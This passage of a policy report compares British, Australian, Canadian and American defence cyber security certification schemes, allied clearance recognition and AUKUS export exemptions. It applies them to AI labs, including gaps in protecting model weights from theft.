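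The rules also apply to a single legal entity rather than a whole corporate group. If a London subsidiary wins the contract and its American parent holds the model weights, the parent's other systems are not automatically in scope. The subsidiary must still show that any service it depends on meets the controls, which may require evidence from the parent.

A lab that sells the UK Ministry of Defence only its ordinary chatbot may still have to meet the new standard. The ministry's *Cyber security for defence suppliers (Def Stan 05-138, Issue 4)* (2024) applies the standard to all its procurements. Rolls-Royce's *MOD Cyber Security Requirements 2025*, guidance from before version 4, exempted off-the-shelf products that anyone can buy, but that exemption may no longer apply.

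### Defence Cyber Certification

Since May 2025, the Defence Cyber Certification (DCC) scheme has allowed suppliers to have an independent assessor check their controls. IASME, a British certification company, runs the scheme for the ministry through a network of certification bodies. According to IASME's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the assessor first reviews the firm's written explanations and evidence, then checks randomly selected samples to see whether the firm applies the controls in practice.

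A certificate lasts three years. Each year, the firm must confirm that it still meets the controls and renew its Cyber Essentials certificate. A firm that wants to move up a level needs a new assessment covering all the controls at that level, including those it has already met.

In March 2026, the UK Ministry of Defence told its buyers to accept Defence Cyber Certification (DCC) certificates. Under its *Use of Defence Cyber Certification (DCC) as assurance of control requirements* (2026), a valid certificate at or above the contract's level satisfies the control requirements of DEFCON 658. A firm with a Level 2 certificate can use it for contracts at Levels 0, 1 and 2, but the certificate does not replace any extra protection that a Security Aspects Letter requires.

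IASME describes certification as voluntary, but the ministry is pushing suppliers to get it. Defence Digital's *One Year of Defence Cyber Certification* (2026) quotes the ministry's director of cyber defence, who has asked all industry partners to reach Level 0 by 31 December 2026. Level 0 has only three controls, so reaching it would provide little evidence that a supplier could stop a capable attacker.

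Any organisation, including a foreign one with no defence contract, can apply for certification at any level. A frontier lab that could not find a sponsor for a Facility Security Clearance could therefore seek a Level 3 certificate now. The certificate would provide outside evidence about the lab's ordinary security, but would not permit it to hold secrets.

### Australia's Essential Eight

The Essential Eight measures that DISP members must meet come from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency:

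- application control, which lets only approved programs run
- patching applications, to close known flaws
- patching operating systems, for the same reason
- restricting Microsoft Office macros, small programs inside documents
- hardening applications, for example by turning off risky browser features
- restricting administrative privileges
- multi-factor authentication, which asks for more than a password
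- regular backups

ASD grades how thoroughly an organisation applies each measure. DISP members must reach at least Maturity Level 2, the second-highest level, which ASD designed to protect against attackers who put more time and skill into a target than opportunists do.

Members could previously meet any one of four standards listed in the Australian Department of Defence's *Cyber Accreditations Standards Fact sheet* (2021): four of the eight measures (application control, patching applications, patching operating systems and restricting administrative privileges), the American standard NIST SP 800-171, Britain's Def Stan 05-138, or ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security. In September 2024, the department raised the minimum to all eight measures so that members' controls would remain effective against attacks. The Australian Industry Group's *New DISP Cyber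 Compliance Requirements* describes a questionnaire of around 120 questions that applicants complete when they join and members complete with their annual reports.

Vikash writes in *IRAP for Defence DISP*, an assessor's guide for firms, that other standards now count only in part. This is probably because they leave more to the company's judgement. ISO 27001 lets a firm choose controls based on its own risk assessment, and the British standard calls for patches to be installed within "industry best-practice timelines". Maturity Level 2, by contrast, gives firms two weeks to patch browsers and office software. A certificate under another standard could support a firm's answers but would not prove that the firm met this deadline.

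The Australian requirement is narrower than Britain's because it covers only the systems a firm uses to correspond with the Department of Defence, but it can still be awkward for a multinational. The department requires the email system a firm uses for its membership to be hosted in Australia, so a lab with one global email service might need a separate one.

ASD has begun to replace the Essential Eight with a new series of guidance. techpartner.news' *ASD evolves Essential Eight, introduces new Essentials series* reports that ASD consulted on the part for office systems until 12 July 2026. Epic IT's *What the Essential Eight retirement means for your DISP membership*, a supplier's guide, predicts that the old and new guidance will run side by side for about two years, with Maturity Level 2 still the DISP baseline.

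### Canada's certification is still being built

The Canadian Program for Cyber Security Certification (CPCSC) opened in March 2025. It protects sensitive government information below the classified levels, so it adds to the Contract Security Program rather than replacing it. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Program Overview* sets out three levels:

- Level 1 has 13 controls, which the supplier assesses itself every year
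- Level 2 has 98 controls and an assessment by an accredited private body
- Level 3 has 200 controls and an assessment by National Defence

Suppliers at Levels 2 and 3 of Canada's program will face an outside assessment every three years and must confirm their compliance every year. Canada adapted the program's controls from NIST SP 800-171, which protects sensitive unclassified information on contractors' systems, and NIST SP 800-172, which adds protection against more advanced attackers. Mondaq's *Phase 1 Launch of the Canadian Program for Cyber Security Certification* reports "no substantial technical differences" between NIST SP 800-171 and the Canadian version.

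Only Level 1 is available so far. In the current phase, from April 2026 to March 2027, suppliers can use an online self-assessment tool, and officials assess the cyber risk of each National Defence contract. The Government of Canada's *Additional information and support for suppliers about cyber security* says that some contracts may name Levels 1 to 3 during this phase but not require compliance until later. The government plans to phase in the Level 2 and 3 requirements from April 2027. This is about a year later than the timetable in Canadian Defence Review's *CPCSC Overview*, under which some contracts would require Level 2 by spring 2026.

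A supplier needs Level 1 certification when it receives the contract, not when it bids. A well-prepared firm can finish the self-assessment in under an hour, according to Mondaq's *CPCSC Certification Isn't One Size Fits All*. A self-assessment this short is weak evidence that the firm's network is secure.

Officials interviewed for Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Evaluation of the Canadian Program for Cyber Security Certification* (2026) said that an earlier voluntary scheme for small businesses had not worked, which gives Canada a reason to make certification compulsory. Britain's open certificate may have the same problem if the ministry only asks suppliers to obtain it.

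### Four schemes and little recognition

The American counterpart is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which also has three levels. CyberWyze's *Navigating Australian Defence & Government Cyber Security Frameworks* explains that Level 1 allows self-assessment, while most firms at Level 2 need an outside assessor.

| | UK: DCC | Australia: DISP cyber rules | Canada: CPCSC | US: CMMC |
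|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | Four | One baseline, with accreditation for classified networks | Three | Three |
| Controls | 3, 101, 138 or 143 | Eight measures at Maturity Level 2 | 13, 98 or 200 | 110 at Level 2 |
| Who checks | Private certification bodies | Defence | The firm, a private body or National Defence, by level | The firm, a private body or the government, by level |
| Systems covered | The firm's critical operations | Systems used to correspond with Defence | Systems with sensitive contract information | Systems with sensitive contract information |

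The number of controls is a poor guide to strictness, because one control can contain many requirements. Canada's 98 controls follow a newer edition of NIST SP 800-171 than the 110 American controls, and NIST merged several requirements in that edition.

No two of these schemes fully recognise each other's certificates. IASME accepts other certificates as supporting evidence, but holding one does not automatically make a firm compliant with the British controls. Canada asks suppliers with an American certificate to contact its program, but does not promise to accept the certificate. In January 2026, Public Services and Procurement Canada reported that the American rule would not allow reciprocity with another country's scheme, although the Canadian and American governments were still negotiating an update to their wider industrial security agreement.

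A Canadian parts maker that sells to both governments may therefore have to pay for two assessments of nearly identical controls. In a 2024 consultation, 46% of Canadian subcontractors expected to spend less than C$50,000 on certification, while 29% of consultants expected it to cost C$150,000 to C$175,000. A large AI lab could easily afford several certificates, so small suppliers would benefit most from recognition. Some Canadian officials suggested seeking recognition from Britain, Australia and New Zealand instead.

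### One control compared: administrator access

All four schemes restrict administrator accounts. Administrators can change settings, read other people's files and switch off monitoring, so an attacker who takes over one of these accounts can often reach everything else.

| Scheme and level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| UK, Level 1 | Users get only the access they need; the firm separates ordinary and administrator accounts; remote users need authorisation for administrator functions |
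| UK, Level 2 | Also multi-factor authentication for sensitive systems, logs of administrator functions, and secure storage of administrator passwords with quarterly audits |
| Australia, Maturity Level 2 | Separate accounts and working environments; no email or web browsing from most administrator accounts; access ends after 12 months without reapproval or 45 days without use |
| Canada, Level 1 | Managed accounts, enforced limits on access and multi-factor authentication |
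| Canada, Level 2 | Also minimal privileges, ordinary accounts for ordinary work, and logs of administrator functions |
| US, Level 2 | Much the same as Canada's Level 2 |

Australia's rule is the easiest to audit, since an assessor can look for an account that nobody has used for 46 days. A British assessor has to judge whether a supplier "closely" manages its administrators. The British wording allows for unusual systems, but two assessors could reach different conclusions about the same supplier.

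These rules make it harder for an outsider to gain administrator access, but they do much less to stop a disloyal administrator. None of the schemes expressly requires a second person to approve copying a sensitive file, so an engineer who runs a lab's servers could comply with every rule in the table and still be able to copy the model weights alone.

### What the schemes leave out for model weights

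Governments built these schemes to stop attackers from reaching defence information through poorly protected suppliers. The typical attack starts with a deceptive email, a stolen password or an unpatched server, and ends with the theft of documents. An AI lab faces the same attacks, so any of the schemes would help it. But RAND places the American contractor rules at SL3, two levels below the top of its security scale.

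The first gap is in protecting model weights while they are in use. The British standard requires suppliers to encrypt laptops and protect data in storage and in transit. But a model can answer questions only while its weights are loaded on accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, and these chips normally process the weights unencrypted. The standard also requires suppliers to prevent unintended transfers through shared memory, but none of its controls deals specifically with accelerators. The Essential Eight is even less suitable, because its rules on macros and browsers are for office computers, and its application control requirement at Maturity Level 2 does not cover servers that are not internet-facing, which usually include those in a training cluster.

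Because model weights are so large, a lab could slow their theft by limiting the rate at which data leaves its cluster. None of the schemes requires this. If the weights took up two terabytes, a thief with a connection of one gigabit per second could remove them in about four and a half hours. Limiting all outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second would extend that to more than 18 days, which would give the lab's security staff time to notice. Such a limit is practical because text answers are tiny compared with the weights, though a busy service would need a higher one. Three British controls would help to enforce it: a list of permitted outside connections, restrictions on removable drives and websites, and yearly tests for hidden ways of getting data out.

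Customers create another problem because they are authorised users. A rival could pay for access, ask millions of questions and train its own model on the answers. That model might reproduce some of the original's capabilities without the rival ever obtaining the weights. The schemes control who may log in, and the British one directs suppliers to look for abnormal behaviour, but none limits how many questions a customer may ask or describes what suspicious questioning looks like.

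The British standard addresses insider threats by requiring background checks, a way for staff to report suspicious behaviour, and prompt removal of access when staff leave. These measures may catch a careless or openly disgruntled employee, but they are unlikely to stop a trusted researcher who needs to read the model weights for her job and has been threatened or paid by a foreign government.

Well-funded states can also buy or discover software flaws that vendors do not know about and so cannot patch. The constant monitoring required by Britain's Level 3 would improve a lab's chances of detecting an intruder who used such a flaw, but Level 3 does not require the lab to keep its weights on an isolated network. Canada's Level 3 may go further because it draws on NIST SP 800-172, but no firm can yet be certified at that level.

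## How allies recognise each other's clearances

Allied governments have long accepted each other's security clearances under bilateral security agreements, in which two governments promise to protect each other's classified information and to vouch for their own firms and people. By contrast, they rarely accept each other's cyber security certificates.

### What a security agreement commits each side to

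Britain uses two kinds of agreement, according to the UK government's *International Classified Exchanges* (2020). The Cabinet Office negotiates General Security Agreements, which are treaties and bind every department. The Ministry of Defence negotiates Defence Security Arrangements, which cover only defence information and often have the status of a memorandum of understanding. Britain's General Security Agreement with the United States dates from 14 April 1961, and a later treaty published by the UK government still relies on it. British and Australian suppliers exchange defence material under a 2018 arrangement. Canada has negotiated such agreements for more than 70 years, and one with Spain, published by the Government of Canada (2026), took effect in April 2026.

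Britain's treaty with Hungary, in force since October 2024, is a clear example of the standard terms (UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain*, 2026). It names a national security authority for each country, the Cabinet Office in Britain's case, and matches their classification levels. Hungary has a level between Britain's OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE and SECRET, and Britain has agreed to protect material at that level as SECRET.

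Each government must protect the other's information as it does its own at the matching level. It may not change the classification or use the information for a new purpose without written approval, and it must consult the other government before disclosing anything to a third party. In Britain, the Official Secrets Act 1989 supports such promises by making it an offence to disclose another state's confidential information in a damaging way.

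A country that gives an ally's information "the same protection as its own" may still protect it differently from the ally. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK-Australia Arrangements for the Handling and Transmission of Defence Classified Information* (2024), British suppliers treat Australian PROTECTED material as OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, with some extra safeguards. They don't need a Facility Security Clearance (FSC) to hold it, and their staff need only basic recruitment checks. An Australian firm that stored the same document in its own office would need to belong to the Defence Industry Security Program (DISP) and have an accredited site.

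These agreements protect only what a government has classified. The 2025 defence treaty between Britain and Australia (UK government, 2025) defines classified information by the laws and policies of the country it comes from, so it does not cover a lab's unclassified model weights.

### A SECRET subcontract from London to Toronto

Suppose a London AI company with an FSC has a SECRET contract to adapt a model for the UK Ministry of Defence, and wants its sister company in Toronto to test the model. The ministry requires suppliers to apply for permission for such work on form F1686. Having the same owner does not appear to exempt the Toronto company, because the requirement covers any company that has no direct relationship with the ministry for that program.

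The London company must consult the ministry's project team before it starts talks with the Toronto company. If it needs to share OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE material during these talks, it must first submit an F1686 application and mention that SECRET work may follow. Once it is satisfied that the Toronto company can do the job, it submits another application for the work itself and sends a copy to the Industry Security Assurance Centre (ISAC).

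The overseas form requires little more than the Toronto company's address, the highest classification involved, a description of the work and the details of the main contract. The form for an uncleared British subcontractor is much longer and also requires directors' dates of birth, past nationalities and recent addresses. The overseas form is shorter because, under recognition, Canada is responsible for checking the people who run a Canadian company.

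ISAC must then ask Canada whether it has cleared the Toronto company. Other treaties probably work much like the Hungarian one, under which the requesting government names the company and the site, gives a reason and states the minimum level needed. The other government replies with the level and expiry date of the clearance, or confirms that there isn't one. If the company has no clearance, Britain can ask Canada to start screening it, which could take six months or more.

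The two countries also use "facility clearance" to mean different things. The ministry approves SECRET work abroad only if the overseas site has a current facility clearance, whereas Canada clears the organisation and separately approves document storage at a site after the contract is awarded. ISAC would therefore have to ask about both the clearance and the storage approval, and the London company might have to sign the subcontract before it could send any SECRET files.

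If the project team approves, it signs and returns the form. ISAC supplies security conditions for the subcontract, because the Official Secrets Act is not suitable for controlling a supplier abroad. The London company also prepares a Security Aspects Letter and sends copies to the project team and ISAC.

ISAC then arranges for the Canadian authorities to supervise security in Toronto. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Contract Security Manual effective August 13, 2020* (2020) requires the Toronto company's security officer to report the contract promptly to the Contract Security Program (CSP). A firm that refuses to disclose classified contracts from foreign governments can lose its clearance.

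F1686 approval does not replace an export licence, although the AUKUS partners have relaxed licensing among themselves.

Before engineers from London can discuss SECRET work in Toronto, they must submit a request for visit. Their security officer confirms their clearances, and the International Visits Control Office, part of ISAC, forwards the request to the Canadian authorities. The British office receives no updates after that, so the engineers must ask their hosts about progress. Approval lets them see and hear classified information in Toronto but not take it away.

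Toronto staff who want to visit London apply through their own government. British officials decide whether the visit is justified and can limit what the visitors see.

**Sending the material.** The Hungarian treaty allows SECRET material to travel through government channels, with an authorised courier or by another agreed method, and the recipient must sign for it. Electronic transfers need encryption that both governments accept. A courier could carry a model's weights on a few drives, but AI teams often exchange new versions during testing, and sending each one by courier would be too slow. The two companies would probably need an approved encrypted link.

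When the work ends, Toronto must return all the classified material to London unless the ministry agrees otherwise.

The published notice periods give some idea of the delay, although the ministry does not publish a processing time for F1686 applications.

| Step | Notice or time needed |
|---|---|
| Visit from Britain to Canada | 6 weeks, plus 1 week for British checks |
| Visit from Canada to Britain | 20 working days |
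| Courier from Britain to Canada | 2 working days |
| Transport plan for a large shipment from Britain to Canada | 10 days |
| Canadian review before sensitive information leaves Canada | May take several months |

The Canadian review could matter most to the London company. If the Toronto testers used sensitive Canadian data, they might have to wait months to send their results back.

### A clearance stays in the country that granted it

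Each government decides under its own rules whether to clear a firm. A treaty between Australia and France defines a facility clearance as a certification under the certifying country's laws and policies. The other government accepts that certification without repeating the inspection. Under the Hungarian treaty, the government that grants a clearance must also monitor the firm where practicable and report a withdrawal or downgrade.

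Recognising each other's clearances saves a supplier from separate inspections by every allied customer, but it makes each government depend on its partners' records. An ally would have had no warning that one of the 13 firms doing SECRET work without DISP membership was not accredited unless it had asked Australia about that firm.

Australia exempts a firm from DISP if it recognises the firm's foreign accreditation under a security agreement. A company with no Australian business registration cannot join DISP, but the Australian Department of Defence accepts that it may still be able to work on classified contracts this way. A British company could therefore do SECRET work for Australia at its cleared site in Bristol, but its British clearance would not cover an office it opened in Sydney to store the same material.

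Canada applies the same principle to its own companies when they expand abroad. According to Mondaq's *It was just a simple corporate restructure until we lost our federal*, a Canadian contractor cannot get clearances through the CSP for facilities or employees outside Canada. Those facilities and employees need equivalent clearances from the country where they are based, and the CSP's international division must approve these clearances before they can access Canadian government information.

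| Situation | What the existing clearance does |
|---|---|
| A British firm works for Australia from its cleared British site | Australia can recognise it |
| The same firm wants to store SECRET material in Sydney | The British clearance does not cover the new site; the firm would normally need DISP membership |
| A Canadian firm wants to store Canadian secrets in its London office | The Canadian clearance does not cover London; the office needs a British one |
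| A British engineer with a Security Check visits a cleared Canadian firm | Canada can accept it for an approved visit |
| The engineer moves to Canada and joins that firm | The engineer needs a Canadian clearance to visit other sites on the firm's behalf |

Governments can also vouch for individuals. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Requesting foreign security assurances* explains that a Canadian firm can ask the Contract Security Program to confirm a foreign employee's clearance with a partner country. If the person has no suitable clearance, the authorities in their home country screen them.

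The Canadian Commercial Corporation tells exporters that a Canadian clearance "is the same as" one from the US Department of War. This is reasonable shorthand for equivalent levels, but it could mislead a firm planning a bid, because American officials would still need confirmation from Canada and a clearance alone does not entitle anyone to American information.

### Common forms and NATO rules

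The Multinational Industrial Security Working Group (MISWG) exists partly so that a supplier with customers in ten countries does not have to learn ten different procedures. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *International bilateral security instruments* describes it as a group of the national authorities responsible for industrial security that promotes common practices and templates. Its members include every NATO country except Iceland, along with Australia, Japan, New Zealand and several others.

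Most suppliers are likely to encounter the group's visit request form. Canada requires it for international visits. The UK Ministry of Defence lets site security staff in member countries arrange visits directly if the visits last no more than 21 days and involve nothing above OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, so cleared firms can hold routine meetings without waiting weeks for approval.

Countries still handle the common visit request forms differently. Norway and Israel will not approve a visit that runs into the next calendar year. Norway accepts only the electronic version of the form, while Israel cannot open that version and needs a Word document. The United States requires a request to reach its system at least 30 working days before the visit.

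Countries also disagree about when a firm needs clearance. Greece, Hungary, Israel, the Netherlands and Slovakia require a facility clearance for British OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE material, although Britain itself does not. The ministry removed Sweden from this list in April 2026.

NATO has its own rules for information shared within the alliance, under a treaty that Canada ratified in 1998 (Government of Canada, *Agreement between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty for the Security*, 1998). A Canadian employee with a national clearance needs a separate NATO briefing, and the employer must keep NATO documents apart from other material. Information remains the property of the member that contributed it, even after NATO includes it in its own documents.

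Australia is not a NATO member, which complicates work that involves all three countries. Under the Canadian manual, only nationals of NATO's 32 members may see NATO material at CONFIDENTIAL or above without special authorisation. Canada counts its permanent residents as nationals for this purpose. An Australian engineer with Canadian permanent residence could therefore qualify, but one on a temporary visa would need special authorisation.

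### Release still needs consent

An agreement lets two governments exchange classified information but does not oblige either to share any. The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Security of Information Agreements / Arrangements (SIAs)* (2024) warns firms that an agreement gives no blanket approval to release classified information. Britain shares its classified information only if the recipient needs it and can protect it, and if the originator (the body that produced it) has agreed in advance. The originator can also attach a caveat that limits who may see it.

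Consent becomes harder to obtain when a project uses information from a third country. If the Toronto company's tests include SECRET American data, Canada needs written approval from the United States before showing the data to British engineers, even though the three countries are close allies and the engineers have suitable clearances.

The same problem can arise with suppliers. If the Toronto company wanted an American cloud provider to process the British material, it would have to send another F1686 application through the London company. AI companies often rent computers from outside providers, so they could face this requirement more often than a manufacturer with its own workshop.

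Nationality can also block access for people Britain has already cleared. The UK government normally needs a partner country's written approval before a non-British employee can see that country's CONFIDENTIAL or SECRET information, unless the employee is one of its nationals. Under Britain's treaty with Hungary, a British-French dual national with the right clearance can see Hungarian SECRET material without special approval but needs it for TOP SECRET.

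This rule could seriously affect an international lab. In the earlier example of a London lab with 500 researchers, 270 obtained clearance within a year. If a third of those 270 were not British, up to 90 would need an ally's approval before using that ally's SECRET data. The lab might have to divide a team that was free to work together on British secrets.

### Each country judges the owners again

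Recognition does little to help an American AI company that wants cleared subsidiaries in London, Sydney and Toronto. Each subsidiary needs its own country's approval, so officials in all three countries will examine the same parent. Even if ISAC decides that the parent poses no unacceptable risk to the London site, the Australian Department of Defence still carries out its own ownership checks on the Sydney company.

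Security agreements can also determine which owners are acceptable. Under the Canadian manual, a firm cannot get clearance if an owner at any level of its corporate structure comes from a country that is outside NATO or has no security agreement with Canada. Read literally, this rule would exclude Australian owners because Australia is outside NATO. Officials presumably mean to exclude only countries that are outside NATO and also have no security agreement with Canada.

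The rule also states no minimum shareholding, so a sovereign wealth fund that owned 4% of an American parent might cause a problem for the parent's Toronto subsidiary if the fund's home country had no security agreement with Canada. Officials probably would not apply the rule to every small investor in a large company, but the company could not confirm that from the manual.

A government may also distrust the owner of a firm that an ally has cleared. Under the Hungarian treaty, it can ask the ally to review the clearance if it gives a valid reason. The ally carries out the review and decides the result, but the requesting government can still refuse to send the firm its own classified information.

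## AUKUS: sharing advanced technology without a licence for each transfer

A firm with a recognised clearance may still need an export licence to receive an ally's defence technology. Until 2024, the American arms-export rules (ITAR) required approval for many transfers to Britain and Australia, including unclassified ones. According to the trade publication Naval Technology, export controls hindered AUKUS, the security partnership that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced in September 2021. Pillar I of AUKUS is meant to give Australia nuclear-powered submarines, and Pillar II covers other advanced technology, including AI. Since September 2024, firms that the governments have vetted can exchange much of this technology without a licence for each transfer.

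### Why close allies needed licences

ITAR covers "defense services" (expert help with military equipment) as well as equipment and technical data. A British firm that received American drawings could need further approval to pass them to another British firm (a "retransfer") or to a partner in Australia (a "reexport").

American control also extends to new products that foreign firms make with American data, even after the AUKUS reforms. Under the US State Department's final rule on the AUKUS exemption (2025), anything a firm makes from data or services it received under the exemption stays subject to ITAR. A British firm could send such a product to an approved firm in Sydney without a licence, but would need American permission to sell it to Norway.

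American staff can also bring a foreign product under ITAR. The US Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024), the interim version of the rule, explains that this happens when an American helps a foreign design team under the AUKUS exemption, but not when an American is merely on the team or gives limited help under a separate authorisation for Americans working abroad. If a London lab asked an American engineer to adapt a model for the British military, the US government's control over the model's later exports could depend on whether she worked under the exemption or the separate authorisation.

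### The three legal changes

Congress started the reform with section 1343 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024, which added section 38(l) to the Arms Export Control Act. The new section required a licensing exemption once the United States had certified its partners' export controls. The United States certified Britain's controls on 16 August 2024, and the exemption took effect on 1 September.

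The exemption is section 126.7 of ITAR. The June 2026 text in eCFR's *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation* sets five conditions:

- the activity must be to or within the territory of Australia, Britain or the United States
- each party must be a registered American person or company, a national government body or an authorised user
- the item must not be on the Excluded Technology List
- the transfer must stay below the values at which Congress has to be notified, and must not involve making significant military equipment abroad
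- the sender must include the standard American statement about permitted destinations

In December 2025, the State Department added a second exemption, for equipment that supports the three countries' armed forces. It lets contractors working with those forces move equipment elsewhere if it originally left the United States with approval.

Britain reciprocated with an open general licence, a standing permission that any qualifying exporter can register to use. The Department for Business and Trade's *Open General Licence (AUKUS Nations)* (2025), made under article 26 of the Export Control Order 2008, covered military and dual-use items. Britain replaced this version on 8 April 2026. The only change that the Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2026/10* (2026) mentions is permission to export to the three countries' armed forces, including when they are deployed.

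Australia passed the Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024. It removed the need for permits for most transfers to Britain and the United States, but it also added three offences to the Defence Trade Controls Act 2012:

- section 10A covers supplying controlled technology to certain foreign people inside Australia
- section 10B covers passing on, outside Australia, certain controlled items that came from Australia
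- section 10C covers providing services related to military items to foreign people outside Australia

The offences have applied since March 2025 and carry a maximum penalty of ten years in prison. They brought Australian law closer to ITAR in exchange for easier access to American technology. An AI company in Sydney can now break the law by showing controlled military software to a foreign employee in its own office. Exceptions include one for citizens and permanent residents of listed friendly countries, so the risk depends on where the company recruits.

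### How a firm becomes an authorised user

American companies qualify most easily, because they need only register with the State Department and be eligible for its licences. British and Australian companies must apply through their own governments, and the State Department vets them too. One commenter on the proposed rule called this second check counterproductive, but the State Department replied that approval by both governments ensures comprehensive vetting. An American AI company could therefore qualify by registering, but its British subsidiary would normally have to apply through the British government.

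The UK Ministry of Defence's *AUKUS* (2024) describes the British process for joining. A senior official at the firm submits an expression of interest, with one form for each legal entity. The ministry then works with the State Department to assess the firm's suitability, especially the risk that it will divert items to undesirable recipients. Once the firm has joined, it must also register for the British licence, then keep records of its transfers for at least four years and let officials inspect them.

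Anyone with access to the controlled items must qualify, including many freight forwarders. For an AI company, this could include cloud providers. The State Department treats data on a server in one of the three countries as being in that country, but the parties to a transfer must still be eligible. ITAR makes an exception for some encrypted, unclassified data. That could cover a provider that only stores a military model's weights, but might not cover one that can read them while running the model.

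Australia offers two kinds of access, set out in Defence Export Controls' *Access Types* (2024).

| | Partial access | Full access |
|---|---|---|
| Who certifies the firm | Australia | The United States, in addition to Australian registration |
| What the firm can skip | Australian permits | Australian permits and American licences |
| Whom it can trade with | Any person or organisation from the three countries that is located in one of them | For items under ITAR, only parties eligible for the American exemption |
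| Main duties | Notify officials before certain transfers and keep records | Keep the records ITAR requires; notify officials only before exports from Australia |
| Processing time | Not stated | Up to 120 days |

### Authorised users and cleared firms

Authorised user status is separate from a security clearance. In Britain, a Facility Security Clearance (FSC) mainly helps a firm move up the queue for that status. The UK Ministry of Defence's *AUKUS Authorised User Community guidance note* put members of an older defence trade treaty with the United States first, followed by firms with existing secure relationships such as an FSC.

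Australia's older trade treaty requires firms to join the Defence Industry Security Program (DISP), and the Australian Department of Defence's *Australian Community membership* also lists checks on foreign ownership, staff clearances and premises. The comparison of partial and full AUKUS access does not mention DISP membership, so a firm that handles only unclassified items may be able to enrol without joining DISP.

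Classified transfers can use the American exemption, but each country's security rules still apply. A British exporter needs written approval to send anything at OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE or above. For work on a British defence contract, this can be the F1686 approval that suppliers already need for subcontracting. For other work, the exporter uses the similar F680 procedure. Material at SECRET also needs an approved transport plan, so a London lab could send a SECRET model to Sydney without an individual export licence but would still need both the written approval and the plan.

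### Dual and third-country nationals

The American rules also decide which employees may see classified items after a firm has received them. Section 126.18(e) of ITAR waives the licence for British or Australian citizens who also hold another nationality. They must:

- work for an authorised user or a British or Australian government body, or be authorised users themselves
- hold a clearance at SECRET or above from one of the three governments
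- be in one of the three countries, or be serving in one of their armed forces

This waiver appears to apply even if a person's second nationality is that of a country to which the United States refuses arms exports, because ITAR exempts the waiver from the usual ban. If so, an engineer with British and Chinese nationality and a Security Check could work on American SECRET material without a separate licence, provided no other restriction applied to the material.

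A French engineer with the same clearance could not use this waiver, however long she had lived in London. Section 126.18(d) can cover third-country nationals, but only for unclassified items and subject to its own conditions. British vetting depends largely on residence, while this waiver depends on citizenship, so an international lab would have to check both before assigning people to a project.

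### AI and the excluded technology list

The American Excluded Technology List names the military items that still need a licence. It includes most missile technology, nuclear weapons items, certain submarine technology and various classified electronic systems. No entry names AI. In August 2024, the State Department dropped a proposed exclusion for source code that could have kept more military AI software out of the exemption.

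AI can still be excluded because of the equipment it serves. Britain's October 2025 licence excludes software for any item on the licence's exclusion list. Where an exclusion covers only "classified" items, the licence defines these as items the United States has classified, so a model containing only British secrets would not qualify as classified.

The table applies the October 2025 licence to some hypothetical systems.

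| AI system | Probable position under the British licence |
|---|---|
| Software for a sonar array that tracks and identifies submarines in real time | Excluded |
| Software that flies a military drone with a range of 300 km or more | Probably excluded |
| Military system that analyses intercepted radio signals for intelligence | Excluded if the United States has classified it |
| Military model that plans deliveries of spare parts | Probably allowed |

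The American list makes an exception for drone flight control systems, so the same software might qualify for the American exemption but not the British licence. The State Department expects some differences between the lists to remain, because each country bases its exclusions on its own export control list. A firm that moves a model between all three countries may therefore have to check three lists.

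### Where commercial weights would fall

The exemption waives only ITAR licences, so it is irrelevant to most of a frontier lab's exports. The weights of a general chatbot would more naturally fall under dual-use controls, which the exemption does not cover. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department placed the weights of the most advanced unpublished models under such controls, but in May it announced that it would rescind the rule.

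The British licence is broader because it covers nearly every item on the main dual-use list. If Britain added model weights to that list without changing the licence, authorised users could send them to each other immediately. Britain would have to exclude the weights from the licence if it wanted to review each transfer.

Putting model weights on the American munitions list could make them harder to share. Category XXI lets the State Department control military items that do not fit elsewhere on the list, and the AUKUS exemption does not cover these items unless the department's written decision allows it. If officials used Category XXI for frontier weights, an American lab would by default need a separate authorisation to send them to its own London office.

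### Results so far

By December 2025, over 700 British and Australian entities had become authorised users. The State Department expects the exemption to greatly reduce licence applications, but its final rule does not give the number or value of transfers made under the exemption. The number of authorised users is weak evidence that the exemption is working, since a firm can enrol and never use it.

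The department also checked licence requests for Britain and Australia against the exclusion list for three months. About 18% concerned items that the list kept out of the exemption. Some of the other 82% may still have needed a licence, because a firm involved was not an authorised user or another condition was not met. The department processed the excluded requests quickly, in 16.6 days on average.

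Companies complained in comments to the department that:

- enrolment was lengthy, burdensome and inconsistent between countries
- they had to check the list of authorised users by hand
- the governments did not announce when they removed a firm
- exclusions for submarine technology would disrupt work under both pillars

These companies have an interest in looser controls, but their complaints about administration are plausible, and the department has acted on some of them. It has simplified reporting for British firms and is exploring improvements to the online list. It has promised to review the exclusions every year for the first five years.

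The exemption's effect on Pillar II's AI projects is harder to judge. In April 2023, the three countries tested AI on drones and ground vehicles in England, exchanging models and retraining them during flight. Later that year, they announced plans to use shared AI to process data from submarine-hunting sensors. Both projects began before the exemption, so governments could cooperate on AI without it. The sensor project is also close to the sonar exclusions, so companies working on similar systems may still need licences.

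The Pentagon reviewed the whole AUKUS partnership between June and December 2025, and the partnership continued. The reforms of December 2025 and April 2026 made it easier to support troops abroad, but neither the final rule nor the British notice reports an AI transfer under the new arrangements.

### Canada remains outside

Canada has an older ITAR exemption for many unclassified items but is not covered by the AUKUS exemption. Companies asked the State Department to include Canada, but it refused because Congress had authorised the new exemption only for Britain and Australia. Canada still benefits from faster licensing, with a target of 30 days for exports under government-to-government agreements and 45 days for most others.

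In an AI project shared between London, Sydney and Toronto, the British and Australian offices could exchange an eligible military model as authorised users, but the Toronto office would need another legal basis to receive it. Canada's involvement could also complicate exchanges between the other two offices, because Britain's October 2025 licence did not allow exports of software that the recipient would build into a product bound for a country outside AUKUS. If the Sydney office were preparing the final version for Canada, the London office could not use the licence to send Sydney its part of the software.

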